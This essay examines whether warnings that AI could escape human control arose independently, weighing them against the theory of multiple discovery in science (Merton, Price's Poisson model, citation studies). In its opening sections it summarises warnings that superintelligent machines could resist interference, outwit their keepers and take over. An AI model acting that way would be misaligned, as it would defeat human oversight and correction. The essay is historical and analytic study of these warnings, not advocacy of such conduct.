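# Multiple Discovery and the Independence of Early Warnings about AI

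## The claim that warnings about AI arose independently

Since the nineteenth century, novelists, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that machines could one day outdo people and escape their control. Many of these people had little in common. The English novelist Samuel Butler published such a warning in 1863, some eighty years before the first electronic computers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies present-day AI, gave another in November 2026. Some who take the danger seriously argue that if such different people reached the same worry independently, it is probably sound.

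The reasoning is familiar from witnesses. Two strangers who give the police the same licence plate are more convincing than one, but only if they really name the same plate, and only if the second did not overhear the first. Even then something can go wrong, because mud on the plate could lead both of them to read an 8 as a 3. Applied to machines, the argument needs three premises:

1. The authors stated the same idea.
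2. They reached it independently.
3. The truth of the idea explains their agreement better than anything else does.

These premises would imply that the idea is probably true. The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery made independently by two or more people a "multiple," and the first two premises together amount to the claim that the warning about machines is a multiple.

If the first premise fails, Butler and Hinton have each made an alarming remark about machines, but there is no agreement to explain. If the second fails, the argument counts one opinion several times. The third can fail even when the writers agreed and worked independently, because something other than the danger may have produced their agreement. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, remarks that people have long feared their creations turning against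 them, and cites *Frankenstein* alongside Butler as an example. Many people could share a fear that old whether or not machines are dangerous.

None of these failures would make the worry false. Someone who finds Alan Turing's reasoning good does not need to know who else reasoned the same way. The failures would affect only whether the number of people who gave the warning adds support beyond the reasons they gave.

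### The worry and the people who voiced it

The AI control concern is the worry that machines more capable than people could displace them or act in ways people can no longer correct. Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, framed the question as whether advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Someone who holds the concern in full thinks that machines can become more capable than people, that such machines may pursue aims nobody intended, and that people may then be unable to switch them off or correct them. Many also think that machines will improve themselves, which would leave little time to react. Each of these is a component claim, and an author can assert one without the rest. Worries about lost jobs, biased software or criminals using chatbots fall outside the concern as long as people can still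 correct the machines. A person can hold the concern and still think the danger is centuries away.

These are the main authors:

- 1863: Samuel Butler, English novelist. Machines will come to hold supremacy over the world, so people should destroy them now.
- 1951: Alan Turing, British mathematician. Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control.
- 1959: I. J. Good, British statistician. A machine that can design better machines will set off an explosion, and the outcome may be utopia or extermination.
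- 1960: Norbert Wiener, American mathematician and founder of cybernetics. People must make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, American mathematician and science-fiction writer. Nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, because it would outwit its keepers.
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, American self-taught AI theorist. The first self-improving AI could gain nearly absolute power, so its makers must make it friendly.
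- 2014: Nick Bostrom, Swedish philosopher. A superintelligent machine with almost any goal would have reason to resist interference.
- 2014: Stuart Russell, British computer scientist at Berkeley. Machines that pursue a badly specified objective will do so at people's expense.
- 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, British-Canadian computer scientist. Machines may soon be cleverer than people and take over.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), posted by Luke Muehlhauser, includes the passages from Butler, Turing, Good and Vinge in a timeline. Hinton has since used stronger language, telling Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that "alien beings" now being created could threaten mankind.

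One-line summaries oversimplify people's views, Turing's most of all. A 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog presents him as a voice of sanity amid the computer hysteria of the 1940s and quotes him in 1951 calling the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote". His sentence about machines taking control dates from the same year. The two remarks are compatible, since the one about control concerns what would follow once machines could think and the other concerns how soon that might be. But a reader would take Turing for an alarmist after seeing only the remark about control, or leave him off the list of people who warned about AI after seeing only the other.

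Yudkowsky and Bostrom came out of the transhumanist network, and much of the suspicion that the warnings were not independent centres on it. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to lengthen their lives and enhance their bodies and minds. Some called themselves extropians. Others, the singularitarians, looked forward to the singularity, a point at which superhuman AI would make progress too fast to follow. The transhumanist network here means the mailing lists, institutes and conferences that transhumanists ran in the 1990s and 2000s, and the groups that grew out of them.

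The extropians mailing list opened in 1991, and according to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public were first proposed there. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The web forum LessWrong and the "rationalist" community around it grew from Yudkowsky's writing. The *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2013 as the date of closer ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

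### Two accounts of where the worry came from

Some histories place the concern within mainstream science. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, begins with Butler and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, then moves to Turing, Wiener and Good before reaching Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Critch and Russell write that fiction authors first "recognized" the risk, which presupposes that it is real. (Russell is himself one of the people on the list.) Burden and colleagues also start from Turing and Good, and describe a speculative field that matured into an academic discipline. These histories are likely to leave readers thinking that the worry deserves a hearing because founders of computing shared it.

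The rival account traces the concern to a subculture. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley; the T stands for transhumanism. Their paper, which Gebru's institute presents on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces the fear to the same subculture, where people who hoped that such a machine would bring utopia began to worry, as it drew nearer, that the plan might backfire. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall found rationalists and effective altruists everywhere among both AI's builders and those sounding the alarm.

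Some critics tie the credibility of the warnings to their source. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) argues that the public cannot judge how grave the warning is without understanding the people who make it, and traces the loudest of them to a "twenty-five-year-old internet subculture". Duncan may well be right about who is loudest now, but the idea cannot have originated there, because Turing, Good and Wiener had all published decades before the subculture existed.

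Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer a more scholarly version. In the abstract of a talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they say that understanding the AI safety community's epistemic culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group comes to accept things as known. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, traces how ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It deliberately studies one community and leaves out parallel ones, so it can show a good deal about how members pass the concern to each other but very little about how often outsiders reach it on their own. Not everyone accepts that such genealogies are informative. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label conveys anything.

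In September 2026 the argument over where the warnings came from became political. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. On 15 September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had then turned on effective altruism. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Critics quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The tactic depends on the claim that the warning belongs to one obscure subculture, because officials can then respond to the movement without addressing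 the warning.

Both sides tend to conflate whether the concern has an authoritative source with whether people arrived at it independently. Descent from Turing lends the concern authority, but it doesn't support the second premise and may even weaken it. If everyone since 1951 had got the idea from Turing, the concern would have only one source, though a distinguished one.

The mainstream histories describe a fair amount of this kind of influence. Burden and colleagues write that Vinge drew heavily on Good. Good had worked with Turing during the war, and a writer in Prospect notes that Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, which presents Wiener as the first of the doomsayers, asserts that his concerns have "no doubt" influenced those of present-day researchers. Its title also shows that a long history can help a sceptic, since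 an alarm that people have been raising since 1960 may look either prescient or habitual.

The subculture account has the same two strands. The first is that the people giving the warning are odd or untrustworthy, which has no bearing on whether they borrowed from each other. The second threatens the argument from independence, because people who read the same forums and learned from the same essays may all be right, but they can't be counted as independent witnesses. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and so shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths.

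### Muehlhauser's timeline

The question of how often people reach the concern on their own came up explicitly inside the network in 2012. On 31 March, Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, posted a timeline on LessWrong with thirteen dated entries, from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993. Most entries pair an idea with a quotation or a plot summary. In his introduction, he concluded that the ideas had grown and changed over many decades as they "passed from mind to mind", rather than springing up all at once in the minds of a few great men.

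The next day Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the site, asked whether the post had been worth the time, since knowing who first had an idea does little to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser gave two reasons for the work. He saw a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, though he reported that he had found none. He also thought an accurate history would reduce hero worship and help people predict, among other things, "how often people independently come to conclusions about AI risk".

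These two statements are in tension. If the ideas passed from person to person, the thirteen entries provide little information about how often someone working alone would reach them. The entries can help with that prediction only if at least some of the authors reached the ideas independently. Both could be partly true. An idea might arise separately in two or three places and spread from each of them, or one component claim might spread while another was repeatedly reinvented. Sorting the entries would then require evidence about who had read whom, but the timeline consists of dates and quotations and has hardly any such evidence. Muehlhauser's failure to find an unfamiliar idea is also consistent with either explanation, since his colleagues could have absorbed the old literature or worked out the same ideas themselves.

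Later readers inferred that one writer had influenced another. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki summary of Muehlhauser's series, pedrochaves wrote that Good can be said to have based his work on John von Neumann's speculations about machines that build more complex machines. But Muehlhauser's timeline had listed von Neumann's lectures as a precursor, which means only that they came earlier.

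The timeline, which one commenter complained was cherry-picked, has a further weakness as evidence of independent discovery because Muehlhauser listed only significant *novel* ideas. When another commenter proposed adding the film *The Terminator*, he replied that he had left it out because it introduced no important new idea. That rule suits a history of firsts but not a count of rediscoveries, because it tends to leave out the second person to reach an idea unaided. The 1966 entry is an exception. It includes Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, in which the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines takes over. It also includes a passage published the same year by a writer named Cade, who argued that nations would have to surrender control to such machines or be dominated by nations that did. Muehlhauser remarked that Cade had argued the same thing,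 but he did not record whether either writer had heard of the other.

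## Multiple discovery

If Jones and Cade had never heard of each other in 1966, their accounts of rival nations falling under the control of their own machines form a small multiple. The discoverers need not be contemporaries. A scientist who unknowingly repeats the work of someone long dead also takes part in a multiple. A singleton is a discovery that only one person is known to have made. That status is provisional, because the same result may yet be found in another person's old notebook.

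The textbook examples of multiple discovery are calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out. Most sociologists who studied such coincidences held that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people care about the problem. Other scholars replied that when thousands of people are trying, some will make the same discovery by luck. If the sociologists are right, repeated warnings about machines suggest that knowledge about machines had reached a point where many people would have seen the same problem, but if luck is the explanation, the repetition may reflect little more than how many people were speculating about machines.

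### From Kroeber to Merton

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued in a 1917 essay, "The Superorganic", that discoveries are inevitable. He thought culture develops from causes of its own, which the biology of individuals cannot explain. In his view, even the greatest inventions take root only in a culture that is prepared for them, and once it is, anyone of above-average intelligence may be able to make them. He used Darwin and Wallace as his example.

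Five years later the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The physicist Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, notes that they collected the cases from histories of fields as different as astronomy, psychology and practical mechanical invention. They appear to have reasoned that if a discovery depended on one exceptional mind, nobody else would have made it. Since somebody else did in each of the 148 cases, the cause must lie in something the discoverers shared, such as the knowledge and tools that their culture had built up. In an analysis of Ogburn's *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport summarised the theory as saying that what a genius achieves is "the inevitable product of the thought of the age".

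A list of this kind cannot support so strong a conclusion. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of later research, points out that it proves only that multiples can happen, because its compilers did not try to survey all ideas. Historians write mostly about discoveries that turned out to matter, and they probably mention a second discoverer more often when the two fought over credit.

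Merton (1961) reported on 264 multiples in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, nearly forty years after Ogburn and Thomas wrote on the subject. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, 8 had six, 1 had seven and 2 had nine.

Merton liked to point out that the theory of multiple discovery was itself a multiple discovery. His paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) named about twenty people who had noticed the phenomenon and drawn much the same conclusion from it, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and Nikolai Bukharin. Not all of them necessarily reached it independently. Bukharin, a leading Marxist theorist, had certainly read Engels.

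### Are all discoveries potential multiples?

Merton's boldest claim was that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), even those missing from his list. He held that singletons were the odd cases that needed a special explanation, whereas earlier writers had treated multiples as curiosities. On this view, a discovery looks like a singleton because something stopped the second discoverer from finishing or from getting noticed.

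Some of his evidence came from unpublished work. The eighteenth-century natural philosopher Henry Cavendish kept many of his results to himself, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Each of those discoveries would have looked like a singleton until someone read Cavendish's papers. Other evidence came from scientists who abandoned a project after reading that a rival had finished it, and from those who published anyway with a note acknowledging that someone else had made the discovery first. Abandoned projects usually do not appear in the histories that Ogburn and Thomas had used.

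Merton also argued from scientists' behaviour. They keep early results secret, rush into print and fight over priority, which would make little sense if they had no competitors. The historian John Hedley Brooke counted this among Merton's more plausible arguments. One purpose of the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange in the United States was to spare researchers the distress of finding, with a manuscript ready to send, that someone else had already done the work.

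Later survey data support him on this point. Clancy describes a 1966 survey in which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom questioned 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. About 63% said that another scientist had beaten them to a result at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Since this was common, many of the singletons in the published record must have nearly been multiples.

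It doesn't follow that every singleton would have become a multiple. A scientist who hurries to publish believes that rivals are close behind, but may be wrong. The words "in principle" also make Merton's claim very hard to refute, because his supporters can always say that someone else would eventually have made the same discovery. Merton saw this difficulty, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling the claim an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

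Merton's theory left room for genius, though in a reduced form. He described a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, but only as a group, so that one genius is worth a considerable number of lesser scientists. He therefore rejected the assumption that people must choose between great minds who cause all the important advances and a social environment that makes great minds dispensable. As partial evidence, he pointed to how many multiples the acknowledged geniuses had taken part in. Other people duplicated some of Newton's results, for example, so his work was not entirely beyond them.

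### What Merton meant by independence

Merton considered the discoverers in a multiple independent even if they had a great deal in common, and he expected that they would. He called the isolated scientist, the Robinson Crusoe of science, a figment. He thought that researchers who live far apart arrive at the same results because they respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". Leibniz, for example, could share Newton's problems without seeing his manuscripts, since both had learned from the same earlier mathematicians.

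Independence in this sense rules out copying, but not a shared source of error. A historian could establish that Turing and Wiener each worked out the danger of intelligent machines without the other's help, making it a multiple discovery, but still not know whether some assumption common to their field had misled them both.

Peebles raises a different doubt, about whether researchers who seem to have had no contact really had none. Half-formed ideas travel through a scientific community in gossip, casual remarks and even what people avoid mentioning, until they reach someone ready to act on them. That person may not remember hearing them. If Peebles is right about how common this is, some of the multiples in the historical lists began as a single idea that spread this way.

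### The people who tried and failed

In 1963, Merton became more cautious about the inevitability of discoveries. He still thought that multiples supported it, because one discoverer's success shows that the discovery would have been made even if the other had failed. But he now wrote that this held "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". The main problem was that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem without success.

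Suppose two people solve a problem. If three people tried, the problem was probably within reach of any competent researcher, but if 3,000 tried, the two who succeeded were lucky. If only 1,500 people with the same odds had tried, there would have been a 37% chance that nobody solved it. Historians would describe both the three-person and the 3,000-person cases as independent discovery by two people.

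Merton's practical concern was research funding. Governments in both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop paying for what they saw as wasteful duplication. He warned that an agency which gave only one grant per problem might make a discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. Duplication had a further use in his view. A scientist can publish a finding that everyone ignores, and a second or third discovery improves the chance that the field will take notice. (He added that multiples help confirm that a discovery is true, though people have occasionally reached the same error independently.)

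The history of warnings about AI has an equally serious gap. Muehlhauser's timeline lists people who foresaw trouble but leaves out the engineers, philosophers and novelists who thought hard about the future of machines and saw no danger of this kind. Nobody knows how many there were.

### Multiples by luck

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how much of multiple discovery can be explained without assuming that discoveries are inevitable. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, representing discoverers, who each reach up to pick one of a thousand apples, representing possible discoveries. Some apples will have two or three hands on them and many will have none, even though the popular apples are no riper than the rest. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this idea into a full rival to the sociologists' theory.

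The mathematics is short. Let n people each have a small probability p of making a particular discovery, and let them succeed or fail independently of one another. The expected number of discoverers is then μ = np. The probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which for large n and small p comes very close to e^(−μ), where e is about 2.718. Working out the other cases in the same way gives the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k discoverers is

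P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! equals 1. If μ = 1, each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, as in Price's orchard. Then P(0) = e^(−1), so about 37% of the possible discoveries are never made. P(1) has the same value, so another 37% are singletons. The remaining 26% are multiples, with two or more discoverers.

In such a world, more than a third of possible discoveries would never be made. A historian would see only the ones that were, and because about 42% of those would be multiples, might wrongly conclude that discoveries are more or less bound to happen. They would be close to inevitable only at a much higher μ. At μ = 5, people would miss fewer than 1% of possible discoveries, but only about 3% would be singletons and nearly all the rest would be multiples. Someone who believes in inevitability has to explain why singletons are so much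 more common than that, and Merton's forestalled discoveries are the natural explanation.

Price compared the formula with Merton's figures. By coincidence, a thousand possible discoveries at μ = 1 would produce 264 multiples, exactly the number that Merton had, so the two can stand side by side:

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
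| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The agreement is impressive for multiples with up to four discoverers. It breaks down for larger ones, with eleven multiples of six or more where the formula predicts fewer than one. No single value of μ would fix this. Under the formula, the ratio of triplets to doublets should equal μ/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets should equal μ/4, and so on, so each neighbouring pair of rows gives its own estimate of μ. Merton's doublets and triplets imply a μ of about 0.9, his triplets and quadruplets 1.3, and his quadruplets and quintuplets 1.8, although the last estimate rests on only 23 cases.

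Luck and culture are more compatible as explanations than they sounded in the debate. The state of knowledge affects how likely each searcher is to succeed, and social needs affect how many people search. Kroeber and Merton could accept the formula and say that they had been explaining μ. But they would have to give up the claim that a discovery must have been inevitable if two people made it, because multiples occur regularly even when μ is low and most searchers fail.

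The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner criticized the model in 1983 for leaving out communication. The formula assumes that one person's success doesn't affect anyone else's chances, but scientists who hear that a problem has been solved move on to another. Brannigan and Wanner proposed a modified distribution, in which each discovery makes a further one less likely, and argued that it explained the historical pattern better than luck alone. On their account, the number of discoverers depends heavily on how fast news travels, because others have more time to repeat a result when it stays obscure.

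Simonton answered with a series of six computer simulations, which added complications such as exhaustion and the sharing of successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of the number of discoverers, but they gave different figures for how many possible discoveries nobody made. Neither side can therefore work out from a list of multiples alone how the discoveries came about, or how many were missed. The 37% in the worked example follows from the simplest version of the model, and it can't be checked against the historical record, which doesn't list the discoveries nobody made.

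The formula also assumes that every discovery has the same μ, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Suppose instead that half of all possible discoveries attract little interest and have a μ of 0.2, while the other half are popular and have a μ of 1.8. The average is still 1, but multiples with six or more discoverers become nearly nine times as common, and the share of discoveries that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%. Uneven attention can therefore produce the large multiples that Merton found while leaving more of the unpopular discoveries unmade.

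### How common multiples are

Modern researchers have tried to count multiple discoveries more completely than the historians' lists do. The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, they normally deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to identify cases where two teams had finished the same work without being able to see each other's results. Clancy reports that they found 2.9% of proteins had more than one discoverer in this sense between 1999 and 2017. Confidential deposits are about as good a safeguard against copying as any field offers, though two teams may still have heard they were in a race.

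Other methods give similar or lower figures. In Hagstrom's survey, 1.2% of the scientists said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that entered the literature of evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. In 5.6% of cases, two or more papers introduced the same term in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high because it includes authors who used their own new term in more than one paper. Patents give the lowest figure, about 0.02%. Until 2013 the American patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a comparable period.

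Michaël Bikard instead searched for pairs of papers that scientists repeatedly cite together inside one set of brackets, which probably means they regard the two as reporting the same finding. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers used similar wording, were published close together and often appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. The method can't reliably measure how often multiple discovery happens, because it works only for papers with enough citations and enough citing articles available in full text. Its strength is that working scientists decide which papers belong together, rather than a historian with a theory. Whether two papers ever report quite the same discovery is disputed. Joint citation is evidence of how readers saw the two papers, but very little evidence of whether their authors had been in touch.

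Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely an ordinary discovery is to go unpublished if its original author abandons it. If a rival has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing the same idea in any given year, the probability that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67%. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it could well rise as related knowledge accumulates.

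Wars have provided a rougher test. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the titles of papers by scientists on opposing sides grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. If the general state of knowledge were enough to produce discoveries, American mathematicians should have made more of these themselves.

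Important ideas are more likely to have several teams pursuing them. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure was likely to earn, using only information available before work on it began, and found that the promising ones drew far more teams. The most popular group of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Structures with more than one discoverer collected 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy suggests that if a rival has a 10% chance of publishing an important idea each year, the probability that it stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12%. He concludes that major discoveries don't depend much on any one discoverer, but minor ones do. The most dependent are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people were looking for them.

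The AI control concern's place on this scale depends on the date. Before the 1950s, hardly anyone had a professional reason to ask what would happen if machines became cleverer than people, so the early warnings resemble Clancy's fragile discoveries. By the 2010s, a large and well-funded field was working on such machines, so it would be unremarkable for the concern to recur at a rate that would have been surprising in Butler's time.

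### Multiples identified from citations

The largest recent test of Merton's theory dispenses with historians and confidential deposits altogether. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched a database of more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, using a measure called the disruption index, or D-index. It compares three groups of later papers: those that cite a given article but none of its references (N_i), those that cite both the article and its references (N_j), and those that cite only the references (N_k). The index is

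D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

If 90 later papers cite an article alone, 10 cite it together with its references and 100 cite only the references, D is (90 − 10)/200, or 0.4. A high value means that later scientists cite the article in place of the work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that such an article mainly replaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. To check this, they took the top 2% of papers by D-index and found that 62% shared a field label with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% expected from random pairing.

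They used this to define a multiple discovery. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D-index above 0.2, and noted the most-cited reference of each. Papers that had displaced the same reference counted as siblings, and a group of siblings counted as a multiple. They then compared the sizes of the groups with the Poisson formula's predictions, and did the same for Merton's 264 cases, the 1,434 multiples that Simonton had collected by hand over a decade, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank. Every dataset had a long tail, with many more large multiples than the formula predicts.

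The agreement across four sources with different flaws is good evidence against a single μ for all of science. Li and colleagues also say the result supports Merton's core claim that discoveries are inevitable, which is harder to accept. If the long tail comes from uneven attention, as the structural biology data suggest, it shows that a few problems attract many researchers. It doesn't show that discoveries on the other problems are inevitable, and in the worked example with two groups, the share of missed discoveries went up. The sample could not reveal such misses anyway, since it contains only successful papers.

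A larger gap is that the method does not test for independence. Li and colleagues describe sibling papers as independent, but their procedure does not check whether the authors had met, corresponded or read each other's drafts. A paper can qualify as a sibling even if its author had studied the earlier one closely. Siblings also have at least one earlier text in common, because by definition they share their most-cited reference. This does not matter if the question is whether science has spare capacity, but if the procedure were applied to warnings about AI, it could count two essays that both built on Good's 1959 argument as independent discoveries.

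Li and colleagues' leading example, the double helix, shows the problem. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick in Cambridge published their double-helix model of DNA, which replaced an incorrect three-stranded model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, at King's College London, independently proposed the double helix the same year, and that science would therefore have advanced even without Watson and Crick.

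The two groups were closely connected. In January 1953 Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson an X-ray photograph of DNA that Gosling had taken under Franklin's supervision. The following month Watson and Crick obtained a report to the Medical Research Council that contained some of Franklin's measurements, from which Crick inferred that the two strands run in opposite directions. Their paper acknowledges that a general knowledge of unpublished results and ideas from King's had stimulated them. Franklin and Gosling, in turn, had seen the Cambridge model by the time their own paper went to press, and they described their findings as consistent with it. The two laboratories arranged for the articles to appear a few pages apart in the same issue of *Nature*, so an algorithm that takes back-to-back publication as a sign of co-discovery would be detecting that arrangement.

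Franklin had worked out part of the structure alone. Her draft from mid-March 1953, written before she saw Watson and Crick's model, already describes a helix with two strands. She might well have completed the structure without them, which is the point Li and colleagues wanted to make. But the actual discovery was not independent, because the people who made it were using the same photographs and measurements.

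Their second example is much better. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no mechanical procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement of formal logic is provable. Turing gave a draft to his Cambridge teacher Max Newman in April, and Church's paper did not reach Cambridge until May. Newman then wrote to Church that Turing had been working entirely without supervision. The proofs also look quite different, since Church used a calculus of functions and Turing used an imaginary machine with a paper tape. But both men were answering a question that the German mathematician David Hilbert had made famous, and Turing had learned of it in Newman's lectures.

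## Sameness: when two warnings state one idea

Church and Turing's proofs of 1936 looked nothing alike, but Turing showed that they rested on the same notion. In an appendix to his paper, he outlined a proof that his imaginary machine and Church's calculus can compute exactly the same functions. Warnings about machines have no such proof of equivalence, so somebody has to decide how to describe what each author said, and a loose description fits more authors than a precise one. Millions of people have thought that machines could be dangerous, but far fewer have thought that a machine able to design its own successors would outwit anyone who tried to switch it off. The number of people credited with the same idea therefore depends heavily on how that idea is described.

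### Kuhn's pioneers of energy conservation

Historians of physics have been arguing about this problem since 1959, when Thomas Kuhn published a study of the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form but is never created or destroyed. Kuhn named twelve Europeans who had each found some part of it, mostly in the 1830s and 1840s, and called it a simultaneous discovery. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes the passage in which Kuhn divided them into three groups of four. Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced a general principle and backed it with figures. Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn held that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate, and calculated that rate, but did not announce a general principle. Karl Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday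 and Justus von Liebig described a single "force" that appears as heat, electricity or motion and cannot be created or destroyed, but gave no figures for it.

Holtzmann could have rejected Grove's general principle without changing his own calculation, so it is hard to say what they both discovered. According to Katzir's *Employment Before Formulation* (2019), Kuhn called the twelve "pioneers" rather than "discoverers" because their ideas diverged so much.

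Even the four with the best claim were thinking about different things. Joule built electric motors and wanted to know how much work he could get from the zinc in their batteries. According to Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, this led him to an experiment in 1845 in which he used falling weights to turn a paddle wheel in a container of water. He reported that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much motive force as an 890-pound weight gains in falling one foot.

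According to Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, the Danish engineer Colding started from the theological belief that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so had to be imperishable. His teacher, the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, told him to do some experiments, and in 1843 Colding reported that friction produces heat in proportion to the work spent. But by 1856 he was also arguing that thinking uses up natural forces, so that their total must fall as minds develop, which is incompatible with modern physics. Kragh still gives Colding a legitimate share in the discovery of energy conservation, whereas the historian Kenneth Caneva, in Katzir's summary, showed that he had neither a concept of energy nor the idea of its conservation.

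In 1970 Yehuda Elkana, another historian of science, objected to calling the episode a simultaneous discovery. According to Katzir, Elkana argued that the scientists had addressed different problems and reached different results. A group in Britain studied how efficiently one mechanical power turns into another, and showed that heat is a kind of motion. A mostly German group studied how animals produce heat and what nature conserves, which led to Helmholtz's mathematical law. The difference in problems does Kuhn's case little harm. People who start from different problems can still reach the same answer, and their agreement is then more impressive, because a mistake in one line of work would probably not turn up in the other. Elkana's claim about different results is more damaging, because if it is right, the two groups did not reach the same answer.

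Later historians have arrived at other totals, even though the episode is well documented. Kipnis reports that Muriel Guedj added three scientists to Kuhn's twelve, making fifteen, whereas Norbert Schirra, who required a numerical relation between forms of energy, counted only four. *Kuhn Revisited*, an abstract for a conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, raises the number of pioneers to twenty, but adds that virtually everyone was in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. A broader definition brings in more people, some of whom are likely to have known each other.

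### Central messages and faint resemblances

The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter rule. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that too little spending can leave an economy stuck with mass unemployment. Some economists thought that Michał Kalecki in Poland, or a group of economists in Stockholm, had made the argument first. Patinkin rejected both claims in *Anticipations of the General Theory?*. He argued that these economists had mostly worked on other problems, and that what they did say about Keynes's problem was not part of their central message. In 1983 he made this a general test: an author discovered a theory only if it was the central message of the work. A passing remark does not count, since its author may never have noticed that it was important.

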